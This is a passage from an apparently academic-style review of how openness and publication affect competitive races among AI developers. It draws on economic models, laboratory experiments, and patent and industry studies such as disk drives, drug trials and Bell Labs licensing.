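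Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't model publication, but a published method that saves computing power is much like an extra resource. If so, sharing methods among a few firms could leave them more resources for safety, while sharing that drew in many new firms would mostly speed up development.

The two models also differ on what one careful lab can achieve. In the account by UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The competing labs in Gan's model have less reason to respond because they can't put the resources they save into safety.

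### Why Bostrom and Gan disagree

Bostrom and Gan mostly describe different degrees of openness. Bostrom's developers share their ideas and code but still build their own systems, so one of them can finish first, and sharing makes it harder to predict which. Gan's labs share so completely that none can finish before the others. For degrees of openness between these two, Gan's model supports Bostrom's concern, because partial openness strengthens the incentive to race when it adds a lab or closes a lead. Bostrom also anticipated Gan's result, noting that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits whoever wins.

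More openness therefore does not always lead towards the outcome Gan describes. Suppose three labs that work in secret begin to publish enough for a fourth to join them, but each withholds its latest findings for a year. The fourth lab intensifies the race, and the long delay preserves most of the reward for being ahead. Shortening the delay to a month would then ease the race, even though it would further narrow the gap between labs. AI developers that publish some methods and keep their best ones secret are much closer to Bostrom's case.

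Complete openness would not resolve Bostrom's objection that a large group of developers will probably include a careless one. In Gan's model, all the labs agree on how dangerous AI is. If one of three labs instead believed the danger was a tenth of what the others think, it would keep adding research to a shared frontier until *V*, as the others measure it, reached 2.5%. By Gan's figures, research would then average about 3% of the labs' computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would be about one in three by the careful labs' estimate. The careless lab could do all of this research alone with about 9% of its own computing power, so the other two could not slow the frontier even by stopping their research.

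## Laboratory and field experiments on races and disclosure

Economic models of races give different results partly because they rest on different assumptions about how competitors behave. Experimenters have tested some of these assumptions by varying how far apart competitors start, whether they can use each other's work, and whether they can see each other's scores.

### Effort when a rival is close

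In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people race in pairs to collect 16 points. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 units of experimental money, or two points for 0.8. If both players bought points, each gained an extra one, which stood for learning from the other's research. The winner received 20 units, worth five Canadian dollars, and tied players split the prize. Everyone ran ten races against changing opponents. In some races the players started level, and in others one had a head start of two or four points. In half of the races, both players started eight points nearer the finish.

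The experiment adapts the race model of Fudenberg and colleagues. In theory, players who are level each buy two points a round, but once one falls two or more points behind, that player quits and the leader slows to one point a round. The participants did work hardest when level, but a gap between them changed their effort much less than the model predicts.

| Gap at the start of a round | Followers who bought nothing | Follower's average effort | Leader's average effort | Combined effort | Combined effort in the model |
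|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 2 points | 21% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 3 points | 33% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 4 points | 53% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1 |

If the gap caused the difference in effort, these figures imply that closing a four-point gap would raise combined effort by about half, and closing a two-point gap by only a tenth. But some players were behind because they had chosen to buy little, so the gap may not explain their low effort.

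The starting positions are better evidence, because Kassab and Xie assigned them. In the long races, pairs that started level wasted 27% of what they could have earned together, mostly by paying for more effort than they needed. Pairs that started four points apart wasted 14%. Part of the difference arises because the leader has less far to go. Allowing for this with a rough interpolation between the long and short races, two players who both had 12 points to go would have wasted about 3.6 units, compared with 2.4 when one had 12 to go and the other 16. Bringing the follower level with the leader therefore still seems to intensify the race.

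The experiment provides less evidence on Cohen and Levinthal's argument that learning from a rival encourages research. After a round in which both players gained the extra point, followers' effort was about 1.0 higher than after other rounds, on a scale from 0 to 2, and level players' effort was about 0.3 higher. Kassab and Xie conclude that spillovers motivate investment. However, players gained the extra point only when both had invested, so the result may just mean that people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next. The experiment also included no races without spillovers for comparison. Finally, both players received the extra point, so it never narrowed the gap between them, whereas a leader's publication would.

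An earlier experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty*, tested a model by Harris and Vickers. Zizzo found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, which conflicts with both the model and Kassab and Xie's averages. In both experiments, though, followers who were slightly behind kept trying. Kassab and Xie's followers chose the highest effort 61% of the time even when they were two points behind. A publication probably makes more difference to a follower far enough behind to consider giving up.

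Closing a gap might also make cooperation easier for a while. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo in which players competing in a research race could choose to work together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started at different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

### Letting competitors use each other's work

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, tested method disclosure on a real research problem from Harvard Medical School. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest website, to write a program that quickly and accurately identifies the gene segments in a genetic sequence.

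Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the volunteers into three groups of about 244 and gave them two weeks. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In another, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it for scoring. The third group switched from secrecy to openness after a week. Competitors could see each other's scores even under secrecy, so the comparison isolates the effect of sharing methods.

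| | Secret until the end | Open after one week | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Programs per active participant | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

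Openness reduced effort. Fewer people took part than under secrecy, and they reported working an average of 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1. If the 60% who reported their hours were typical, the open group spent about half as much time in total. The open group still produced the best program. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, about 34 programs each, and they concentrated on the approaches that scored well.

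The gap at the top was also narrower under openness, where the best program led the 90th percentile by six points, compared with 24 under secrecy. The median hardly differed between the two groups, so sharing helped the strongest followers catch up but did little for the typical one. One would expect this if using other people's code takes skill. Less effort and faster progress can also occur together in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's spillover model.

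Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one contest under each rule, so one or two exceptional programmers could account for much of the difference in the best score. The group that switched rules halfway fell between the others on participation, submissions and best score, which is reassuring. The prizes also differed. Each group had $1,000 a week, but in the open group only half went to the best programs, and the rest went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. This split may have discouraged some people from entering.

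The problem also suited copying, because a few approaches were clearly better than the rest. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that early sharing could lead everyone to settle on a poor approach when nobody yet knows what works. If AI developers all refine the same published method, they could likewise improve it quickly but miss a better one.

In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) separated the search for a breakthrough from the work that follows it. In groups of four, 120 people searched a grid for treasures hidden in clusters of three, and another 34 played alone. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 units and the other two 80 each, while each search cost between 5 and 35 units. In half of the groups, only the person who found the first treasure in a cluster could search around it, while in the other half anyone could.

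Players searched for new clusters in 53% of rounds when findings were open and 60% when they were protected, a difference that could be due to chance. Immediately after someone found a first treasure, players searched in 90% of rounds under openness and 78% under protection. But under openness, players wasted more of their searches because several of them often dug in the same place. Groups needed 8.4 searches per treasure under openness and 7.0 under protection.

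Openness therefore increased effort in the treasure hunt and reduced it in the programming contest. One likely reason is that discoverers could keep more of the value in the treasure hunt. The first finder always kept the 320 units and risked losing only the two smaller treasures, a third of the cluster's value, while the programmers had to reveal the work that would decide the prize. A developer that earns most of what it can from a method before publishing it is more like the treasure hunter, and one that publishes immediately is more like the programmer.

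Lampert and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people give too little weight to large but rare rewards. Participants who played alone searched about as often when the first treasure was worth 260 units as when it was worth 320. AI companies that calculate their expected returns may respond more strongly to losing part of the reward.

### Showing only the score

In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) tested progress disclosure on 96 students, who competed in pairs for $10. In each of ten periods, a player could pay $1 to draw a random score, and the highest score at the end won. Each pair made 8.5 draws on average when players saw only their own scores, and 7.5 when they could also see the leading score. Both players drew less often as the leading score rose.

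Followers searched more than leaders, unlike in Kassab and Xie's races. In the sixth period, when the leading score was 15 or lower, followers who could see it drew 48% of the time and leaders 21%. Much of this difference comes from the rules. Kassab and Xie's players had to build up points over many rounds, whereas here a follower could overtake with one lucky draw, and a leader gained nothing from a draw that didn't beat its existing score. AI developers are in between, since they build on earlier work but can also leap ahead with a new method.

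A leaderboard can also increase effort. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. According to Hudja and colleagues, Lemus and Marshall estimated that a public leaderboard led to more submissions and a better winning entry, and found support for this in contests they ran with students.

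The length of the contest may explain the difference. In Hudja and colleagues' model, seeing a high score discourages followers most when they have little time left to beat it, and a leaderboard increases effort if the contest is long enough. AI developers have no fixed deadline, so published benchmark scores seem more likely to increase their effort than to make them give up.

### Choosing between safe and fast development

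In the AI race experiment of July 2026, players chose how carefully to develop a technology rather than how much to spend. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

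Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. If the winner had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both higher levels. When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose unsafe development in a nine-round race could expect about 7 units each, while two who always chose safe development would get 59 each.

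Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general willingness to take risks would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

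The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out what each player had done in the first round. By contrast, among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

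Even if the effect is real, helping followers catch up might not make a race safer. Suppose a publication closed a one-step gap between two players who had both just chosen safe development. By the same estimate, the follower's odds of an unsafe choice would fall by about a quarter, but the former leader's would rise by about a third. Total risk-taking would hardly change, but more of it would come from the player who had been ahead. For AI, that could be worse if the most capable systems are also the most dangerous.

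### Small stakes and fixed rules

Most of these players competed for a few dollars or pounds. The programmers could win up to $500 a week and some recognition from their peers, far less than AI developers expect to win. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a larger prize makes sharing less attractive to a leader, but none of these experiments tested how the size of the prize changes the effect of openness. Kassab and Xie capped effort at two points a round, and players who were tied were already close to that limit. An AI developer whose rival catches up can raise more money, so the experiment may understate how much a race can intensify.

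Inexperience may have the same effect. In the second half of each session, Kassab and Xie's players behaved more like the model, and the differences in effort between level players and followers grew. Experienced managers might therefore respond to a gap more strongly than people who have just learned the rules. However, an AI company has a reason to continue even when it is far behind, because it may lose its staff and investors if it stops competing, whereas a student who stops drawing scores keeps the money.

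The experimenters also decided what became public, so a leader could not publish an old method while hiding a better one, or sell a method to a rival. Boudreau and Lakhani's programmers had some control over disclosure because they could delay submitting their code, but they then had to wait to learn their score. Sharing did not change the prize money, whereas AI developers that share their methods may have to charge customers less.

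In the AI race experiment, a setback hurt only the winner. If a setback had wiped out both players' earnings, a follower would have had more reason to care how carefully the leader behaved.

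## Natural experiments on disclosure in other industries

Firms that choose to publish their findings usually differ from firms that keep them secret. They may have less to lose, for example, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of publishing. A law, a court settlement or a war can impose disclosure or secrecy on firms regardless of their preferences, so the results are better evidence of what disclosure does.

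Most of these events concern patents. An inventor who wants a US patent must describe the invention clearly enough for an expert to make it, and later patents cite earlier ones that they build on or resemble. Economists count these citations to estimate how much further invention a finding led to. The count is a rough measure of progress, partly because patent examiners add citations to work that the inventor may never have read. Economists can also learn little from it about how hard firms worked or how far ahead some were of others.

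### Earlier publication of patent applications

Before the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999, a US patent application stayed secret until the patent office granted it, which took about three and a half years on average. Failed applications never became public. Under the new law, the office published most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle invention.

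Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested the law's effects on 316,563 US patents whose owners had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. The European Patent Office had always published applications after 18 months, so the law changed only when the US application was published. If an invention proved important, later inventors should have cited both versions more often, so a change in citations to the US version alone suggests that the law was the cause.

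| Outcome | Change after the law | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in the first five years after publication | +5.7% | Progress |
| Citations in the first ten years after publication | +14.7% | Progress |
| Time from application to the first few citations | −25% to −29% | Speed at which others catch up |
| Similarity to a typical later patent in the same field | +12% | Spread of ideas |
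| Similarity to the closest later patents | −2.1% | Duplication |
| Research spending of firms that lost a further 16 months of secrecy | +4% | Effort |

Typical later patents became more like the published ones, while those that would have been most similar became less like them. Inventors seem to have built on what they read and avoided repeating it. They also abandoned up to 5% fewer applications, presumably because they could see earlier when somebody else had already invented the same thing. These effects probably understate the value of publication, because anyone could already read the European versions. Most of the effects were larger when Hegde and colleagues based the comparison on Japanese versions, which few American inventors could read.

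The number of patents is a less reliable sign of progress. American applications rose by about 12% relative to European ones, but the new patents were less original, and their owners were less likely to pay to renew them. Inventors were apparently making smaller advances and patenting more of them.

The last row of the table is the only direct evidence on research effort, and it contradicts the simplest spillover models, which predict less research under openness. Among American listed companies, those in fields where the patent office had been slow lost the most secrecy, and they increased their research spending relative to the others. The increase was largest in fields where technology moved quickly and in fields where inventors valued secrecy most, although dividing the companies this way leaves few in each group.

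This estimate is less reliable than the others because the slow fields included digital communications, which boomed and crashed in the same years. A patent in that field took 48 months, compared with 19 for artificial flowers and wigs. Hegde and colleagues found that the most and least affected companies had similar spending trends before the law, but the crash could still have affected them differently afterwards.

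Even if the estimate is right, the law did more than make firms share. Each firm gave up some secrecy but could read other firms' applications sooner. Patent owners could also claim royalties from anyone who used a published invention while the application was pending, if the office later granted the patent in substantially the same form. Inventors could still keep an application secret by giving up patents abroad, and 8.6% of successful applicants did so.

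Protection also helped with Arrow's problem that a buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it. A buyer could now read the application but still had to pay to use the invention. Hegde and Luo (2018) found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that, after the law, biomedical firms struck licensing deals about ten months sooner. A leader that earns money from its followers' progress through licensing has less reason to cut its research when they catch up.

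The average change in secrecy was also modest, at about two years in the 2022 paper and about a year and a half in the version published in 2023.

### Access to findings that are already public

A published finding is of little use to people who can't get hold of it or aren't allowed to use it. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search the full collection of US patents had to travel to Washington or to a patent library. In 1975 there were 20 of these libraries, mostly in the industrial Midwest and along the East Coast. The patent office added more, and by 1997 every state had at least one.

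*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the area within 15 miles of each new patent library with areas around other libraries in the same state that held government documents but no patent collection. Patenting rates in the two groups had been similar beforehand. After a patent library opened, local patenting rose by 8% to 20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%, and the additional patents were no worse than the earlier ones. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away.

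The increase came mainly from patents containing technical words new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country. This suggests that inventors picked up ideas from other regions, which makes the study one of the few that bear on the gap. Chemistry gained most, probably because chemical patents describe their inventions in specific and usable detail. Vague patents helped followers less even when they could read them, and the same is presumably true of vague research papers.

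Libraries had to apply to join the programme, so their locations were not random. But selection could explain these results only if librarians had predicted when and where patenting was about to rise. A more important limitation is that the study can't detect whether better access discouraged the original inventors. They could live anywhere, including in the comparison areas, so a nationwide fall in their effort would not appear as a difference between areas. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that easier access might reduce the incentive to do research.

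Permission to use a finding can matter as much as access to it. In 1956 the Bell System, which ran nearly all long-distance telephone lines in the United States and made its own equipment, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all US patents in force. Before it, other firms could read these patents but had to negotiate with Bell and pay 1% to 6% of their sales to use them.

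*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matched 4,533 of Bell's patents with about 70,000 others of the same age, field and number of earlier citations. The two groups attracted citations at the same rate until 1954, when Bell first offered to license its patents as part of a settlement. Over the first five years of free licensing, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by about 6%. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, later called the antitrust suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

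The free licences did not help Bell's competitors in telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's inventions but had hardly anyone to sell to. The extra innovation took place in other industries, and it was lasting, according to the final version of the study (2020). The settlement therefore increased innovation and helped small firms catch up with large ones, but it did little to narrow the gap between Bell and its direct rivals.

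The Bell case also provides only weak evidence on how a leader responds to losing control of its findings. Bell built less on the freed patents and moved its research towards telephones, but its use of the patents fell by less than use elsewhere rose. Regulators set Bell's prices to give it a steady return, and the settlement kept it out of the industries that benefited, so it had few customers to lose. Because Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on future patents, the settlement was closer to a one-off release of old findings than to a rule that everything must be free.

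### Enforced secrecy

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in 25 filed. Until the order ended, an inventor could not obtain the patent and could go to prison for describing the invention to anyone without permission. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders together in November 1945.

The patent office had chosen important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing them with other patents would be misleading. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) instead compares secret patents with others from the same field and year, and examines whether the difference between them changed over the course of the war. Because the secrecy orders had a common end date, they delayed patents by about two and a half years if the inventor had applied in 1940 or 1941, but by almost nothing if the inventor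 had applied in 1945.

Across all firms, longer secrecy made no detectable difference to whether a patent was later cited. Among firms without wartime research contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to be cited than one from 1940. Contractors could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, which may be why secrecy affected them less. The result is somewhat uncertain because it appears only among firms without contracts, and because patents did not list citations until 1947.

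Most of the difference came from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and it faded later. Because of secrecy, the country seems to have lost a few years of follow-on inventions, but not the original ideas. Secrecy also worked as the government intended, since new technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945 onwards. A leader can apparently use secrecy to protect its lead, but it then loses some of the progress that others on its own side would have made.

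The orders also reduced effort, or at least moved it elsewhere. Firms that had received many of them were less likely to patent in the affected fields until at least 1960, especially if they were small or had no government contracts. But the orders kept firms from profiting from their inventions as well as from disclosing them. The chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, though by 1949 these terms were no longer rarer than those from other patents. An AI developer that keeps a method secret can still sell the model it trained with it. The firms' withdrawal therefore supports Arrow's argument that firms avoid research they can't profit from, but it isn't evidence that voluntary secrecy reduces effort.

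Celera, the company that raced the public Human Genome Project, sold access to its gene sequences and restricted what customers could do with them until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on Celera's genes by 20% to 30%. The restrictions lasted two years at most, but their effects persisted after they ended.

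Patents on genes seem to have done less harm. Watzinger and colleagues cite Sampat and Williams, who found no effect of gene patents on follow-on research. The difference may arise because a patent makes the sequence public even while it limits commercial use. Both findings concern progress after a discovery, and neither measures how hard Celera and the public project worked to make the discovery.

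### Useful knowledge and lost business

Economists can measure knowledge spillovers separately from business stealing because the firms that learn from a company's research are not always its competitors. For example, makers of medical scanners and telescopes may use similar optics but have no customers in common.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, applied this idea to American companies. They measured how close two firms were in technology by the fields in which the firms patented, and in the market by the products they sold. They used tax credits for research to isolate changes in spending that did not simply reflect new opportunities common to all firms. They found that research helped other firms through useful knowledge more than it hurt them through lost business, so the return on research was at least twice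 as high for society as for the firm that paid for it.

This finding bears on overall progress, but it is hard to apply to a few AI developers that use similar methods and sell to the same customers, because the firms that learn most from a publication are also the ones most able to take business from the firm that published it.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) examined this kind of loss more directly in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*. They linked 800,000 scientific papers by American companies to the patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. They counted how often each of 3,807 firms used its own papers and how often its rivals used them, giving close competitors more weight.

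Firms published more when their own patents used their papers, and less when rivals' patents did. In the estimates that use tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting, a 10% increase in rivals' use of a firm's papers was associated with the firm publishing about 1.4% fewer papers. One extra use by the firm itself offset roughly one and a half by rivals. The stock market also valued a firm's science more highly when the firm used it and less highly when rivals did.

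A firm can't easily escape this trade-off by publishing only what rivals won't want, because findings that are valuable to the firm are usually valuable to others too. Papers that a firm used in its own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for papers it did not use.

Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A fall in publications is also hard to interpret, since a firm may be doing less research or keeping more of it secret. National statistics suggest that firms did change what they worked on. Basic and applied research fell from over 31% of American companies' R&D in 1985 to about 20% in 2008, while the share of later-stage development rose. Over the period of the study, rivals' use of corporate science rose by about 350% and firms' use of their own by about 150%. By the paper's rough calculation, these changes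 could account for up to 40% of the fall in corporate publications.

The published version (2021) concludes that firms are likely to shift from research to development as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science. Total spending need not fall. A company may work just as hard on its next product while doing less of the research that later products depend on, so the race could stay intense while long-run progress slowed.

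### Patents, copying time and computing power in AI

The findings of the two studies that measure firms' own research seem to conflict. Companies spent more on research after the 1999 law exposed their inventions sooner, but published less science when rivals used it. The most likely reason is that patent owners kept a claim on their inventions, while anyone can use a scientific paper for free. AI developers rarely rely on patents, so a published training method is closer to a scientific paper. The 4% increase in spending is therefore a poor guide to the effects of one AI developer's openness.

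A rule that made every AI developer publish would, like the 1999 law, give each developer access to the others' findings, but it would not provide the same protection. None of these events combined compulsory sharing by all competitors with free use of what they shared, so none of them tests Gan's prediction that full publication would slow a race.

Timing matters just as much, because AI developers catch up in months. If rivals take four years on average to match a patented invention, Commey's formula gives a 42% chance that a given rival still has no substitute after three and a half years, and a 69% chance after 18 months. Earlier publication is therefore more likely to give rivals something valuable. If rivals need only four months, about as long as open models trail closed ones, the chance after 18 months is about 1%. A rule for AI would have to require publication within six weeks to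 reveal findings while the chance is still 69%.

Research has moved this fast in other fields too. According to a former Bell Labs researcher quoted by Arora and colleagues, other laboratories made important further discoveries within a few weeks of IBM announcing high-temperature superconductivity in 1987. Xerox, by contrast, faced hardly any competition when it patented a whole range of copying techniques around 1950. When others can build on a discovery within weeks, a firm gives up much of its advantage by publishing, but secrecy may not keep it ahead for long either.

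Scarce computing power probably changes who benefits from disclosure. Bell's patents helped small firms most, because a small electronics company could use a transistor patent without building anything on Bell's scale. A small AI company that reads a frontier training recipe usually can't afford to follow it. It is more like Bell's competitors in telecommunications, who had the technology but lacked something else they needed. Published methods should therefore narrow the gap mainly between developers that already have a lot of computing power. Open weights can help smaller companies too, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

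Weights and papers may also affect research differently, as the theory of absorptive capacity suggests. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found that established American firms hardly responded to new university knowledge by itself. They did more research when universities trained scientists they could hire, and less when universities produced finished inventions. An open-weight model is closer to a finished invention, and a paper is closer to knowledge by itself. However, universities don't compete with firms the way AI developers compete with each other, and a detailed training recipe is more immediately useful than most academic papers.

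When chips are scarce, disclosure also can't increase every developer's research at once. A developer that wants to respond to a rival's publication must outbid others for computing power or take it away from its own customers. Avoiding duplicate work then becomes more valuable, because each experiment a developer doesn't have to repeat leaves room for a new one. The effects of the 1999 law suggest that firms do use published findings to avoid duplication if they see them before starting the work. In AI, a method published after a four-month delay may appear too late to keep rivals from running the same experiments.

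## How hard firms raced in disk drives, drugs and other industries

A narrower gap intensifies a race only if firms work harder when a rival is close. In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a two-stage race, they do, and the leader works harder than the follower. Economists have compared such predictions with data on firms' products, budgets and patents. Most of these firms were close together or far apart for reasons other than publication.

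### Disk drives

In the 1970s and 1980s, disk drive makers competed to store more data on a disk of a given size. The densest drives sold at much higher mark-ups, and patents gave little protection, so firms profited mainly by being ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, used storage density to measure how far each firm trailed the leader between 1971 and 1988.

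Lerner measured whether a firm brought out a denser drive than its last one, how much denser it was, and how long it took. Gilbert reports that firms whose best drives had 25% to 74% of the leader's density innovated most on all three measures. The leader was less likely to improve its drives, improved them by less, and took longer. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods with many entrants. Rivalry should matter less in both cases, so the weaker pattern supports the view that rivalry was part of the cause.

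One explanation is that a leader's new drive mostly replaces sales of its own older drives, while a follower's takes customers from other firms. Arrow made the same point about monopolists. Similarly, after a 1975 antitrust settlement forced Xerox to license its patents, established copier makers tended to enter parts of the market where their new machines would hurt other firms' sales and not their own, according to Gilbert.

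But followers may also improve faster because a density is easier to reach once another firm has achieved it. Lerner measured product improvements, not research spending, so a follower could have gained ground without working harder than the leader. Each firm also had about 25 rivals. If all had spent the same, each would have had only a 4% chance of being the next leader, so most leaders would have lost their place even if they had outspent every rival.

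Lerner's estimates imply that if a publication had lifted a half-way follower to the frontier, the firm would have improved more slowly afterwards. Part of the slowdown would have come from having nothing left to copy, so it would be weak evidence that the firm was trying less hard. Lerner also found that the number of competitors made no difference to how fast leaders or followers improved. But one firm more or less may not matter in a market of 25, while a fourth AI developer joining three others might.

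Some firms have reacted openly to a rival's progress. Doraszelski gives the example of Intel's response to Transmeta, a small chip company that unveiled a very low-power processor in 2000. Intel promised to match it by the middle of 2001 and announced technologies that would put Intel ahead in 2002 or 2003. Firms can make such promises without acting on them, however, so changes in their budgets are a better test.

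### Drug companies' research budgets

For *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained confidential records from ten large drug companies. The records covered more than 17 years and listed spending by research programme, such as work on one type of blood-pressure drug. Half of the companies were American and half European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's drug research (Cockburn, *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?*, 1999).

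If these companies were racing, one company's increase in spending on a programme should have led the others to spend more on theirs. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between companies' spending, and it disappeared once they accounted for new scientific opportunities that affected every company. The most useful sign of such an opportunity was a paper that became one of the year's hundred most cited in the life sciences. Changes in spending were not correlated either. A company's spending on a programme the year before best predicted what it would spend next, because companies usually kept funding steady for three to five years.

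A company was also about 2% more productive when its competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar. In a race for a single prize, by contrast, each discovery should leave less for everyone else. Gilbert notes that in several of the estimates, rivals' discoveries even led a company to spend more.

In drug research, more than one firm could profit from the same line of work, but the rewards were very unequal. Squibb patented the first ACE inhibitor, a drug for high blood pressure, in 1977, and nine companies patented others over the next eight years. In 1990 the two earliest, Squibb and Merck, still had 90% of American sales. Much like trailing AI developers, the other companies had kept going, in a market where coming third brought little.

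Cockburn and Henderson do not conclude that companies ignored their rivals. Each company may have taken the competition into account when it set its budget and then had no reason to change it. A company might also match a close rival but give up against a distant one, and the two reactions could cancel out in the average. The records cover drug discovery but not the trials that follow, where companies may behave differently. They are good evidence that companies don't automatically match each other's budgets, but they don't show what happens when a particular gap closes.

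### When a rival's drug fails

Companies react more visibly to the results of clinical trials. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 phase II projects from 1997 to 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Rivals learn quickly when a company drops a drug at this stage, so Krieger could measure whether they then dropped their own.

A rival's failure reduces the competition a firm faces, but it may also be a sign that the firm's own project will fail. Suppose two companies are testing drugs that act on the body in the same way. There is a 50% chance that this mechanism can treat the disease, and if it can, each drug has a 60% chance of success. A successful drug is worth $100 million if the other fails and $60 million if both succeed, and finishing the trial costs $20 million.

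| | Company's chance of success | Expected value of finishing the trial, before its cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news about the rival | 30% | $22.8m | Continue |
| Rival's drug fails | 17% | $17.1m | Stop |
| Rival's drug succeeds | 60% | $36.0m | Continue |

The rival's failure leaves the company with the whole market but makes its own drug look so unpromising that the company stops developing it. If the two drugs had unrelated mechanisms, each with a 30% chance of success, the rival's failure would instead raise the expected value of the company's drug from $26.4 million to $30 million.

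Krieger found that the scientific lesson of a rival's failure usually outweighed its effect on competition. In an average quarter, companies dropped 1.2% of their projects. They were about twice as likely to drop a project in the six months after a rival's project with the same mechanism failed in the same disease, and 17% more likely to drop one after a failure with the same mechanism in a different disease. A failure in the same disease with a different mechanism made no clear difference on average. But where few companies were developing drugs for that disease, losing a competitor this way made the others significantly more likely to continue.

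Krieger roughly estimates that companies would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% more, if they had not learned from each other's failures. That learning redirected more than $2 billion of research money. The companies may have spent it on better projects, so disclosure may not have reduced their total effort. Companies also took riskier projects into trials when many others were testing the same mechanism, perhaps because they expected to learn from those trials and could stop their own early.

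AI developers seldom announce which training runs failed. If they did, rivals would probably use the computing power this saved them for other experiments, which would speed up progress without making anyone race harder. Developers do announce successes, but Krieger did not study those. In the example, a rival's success with the same mechanism makes the company more eager to continue, as in Angenendt and Ganglmair's model when firms do similar research.

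### Escaping a level rival

The drug studies don't measure how far apart rivals were, but that gap is central to the model in *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005). Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When one is ahead, it earns a profit of π a year and the follower earns nothing. When they are level, each earns a smaller profit, which shrinks as competition becomes fiercer. A firm that spends *n*²/2 a year has a chance *n* per year of moving up one step, and a follower can also catch up by copying, which costs it nothing, at a rate of *h* per year.

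Tougher competition has opposite effects on the two kinds of industry. Level firms earn less while they stay level, so they gain more by getting ahead and do more research. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A follower does less, because its reward for catching up is to become one of two level firms that earn little. If Δ is the share of the leader's profit that a level firm would gain by getting ahead, the efforts of a level firm and a follower are

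n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

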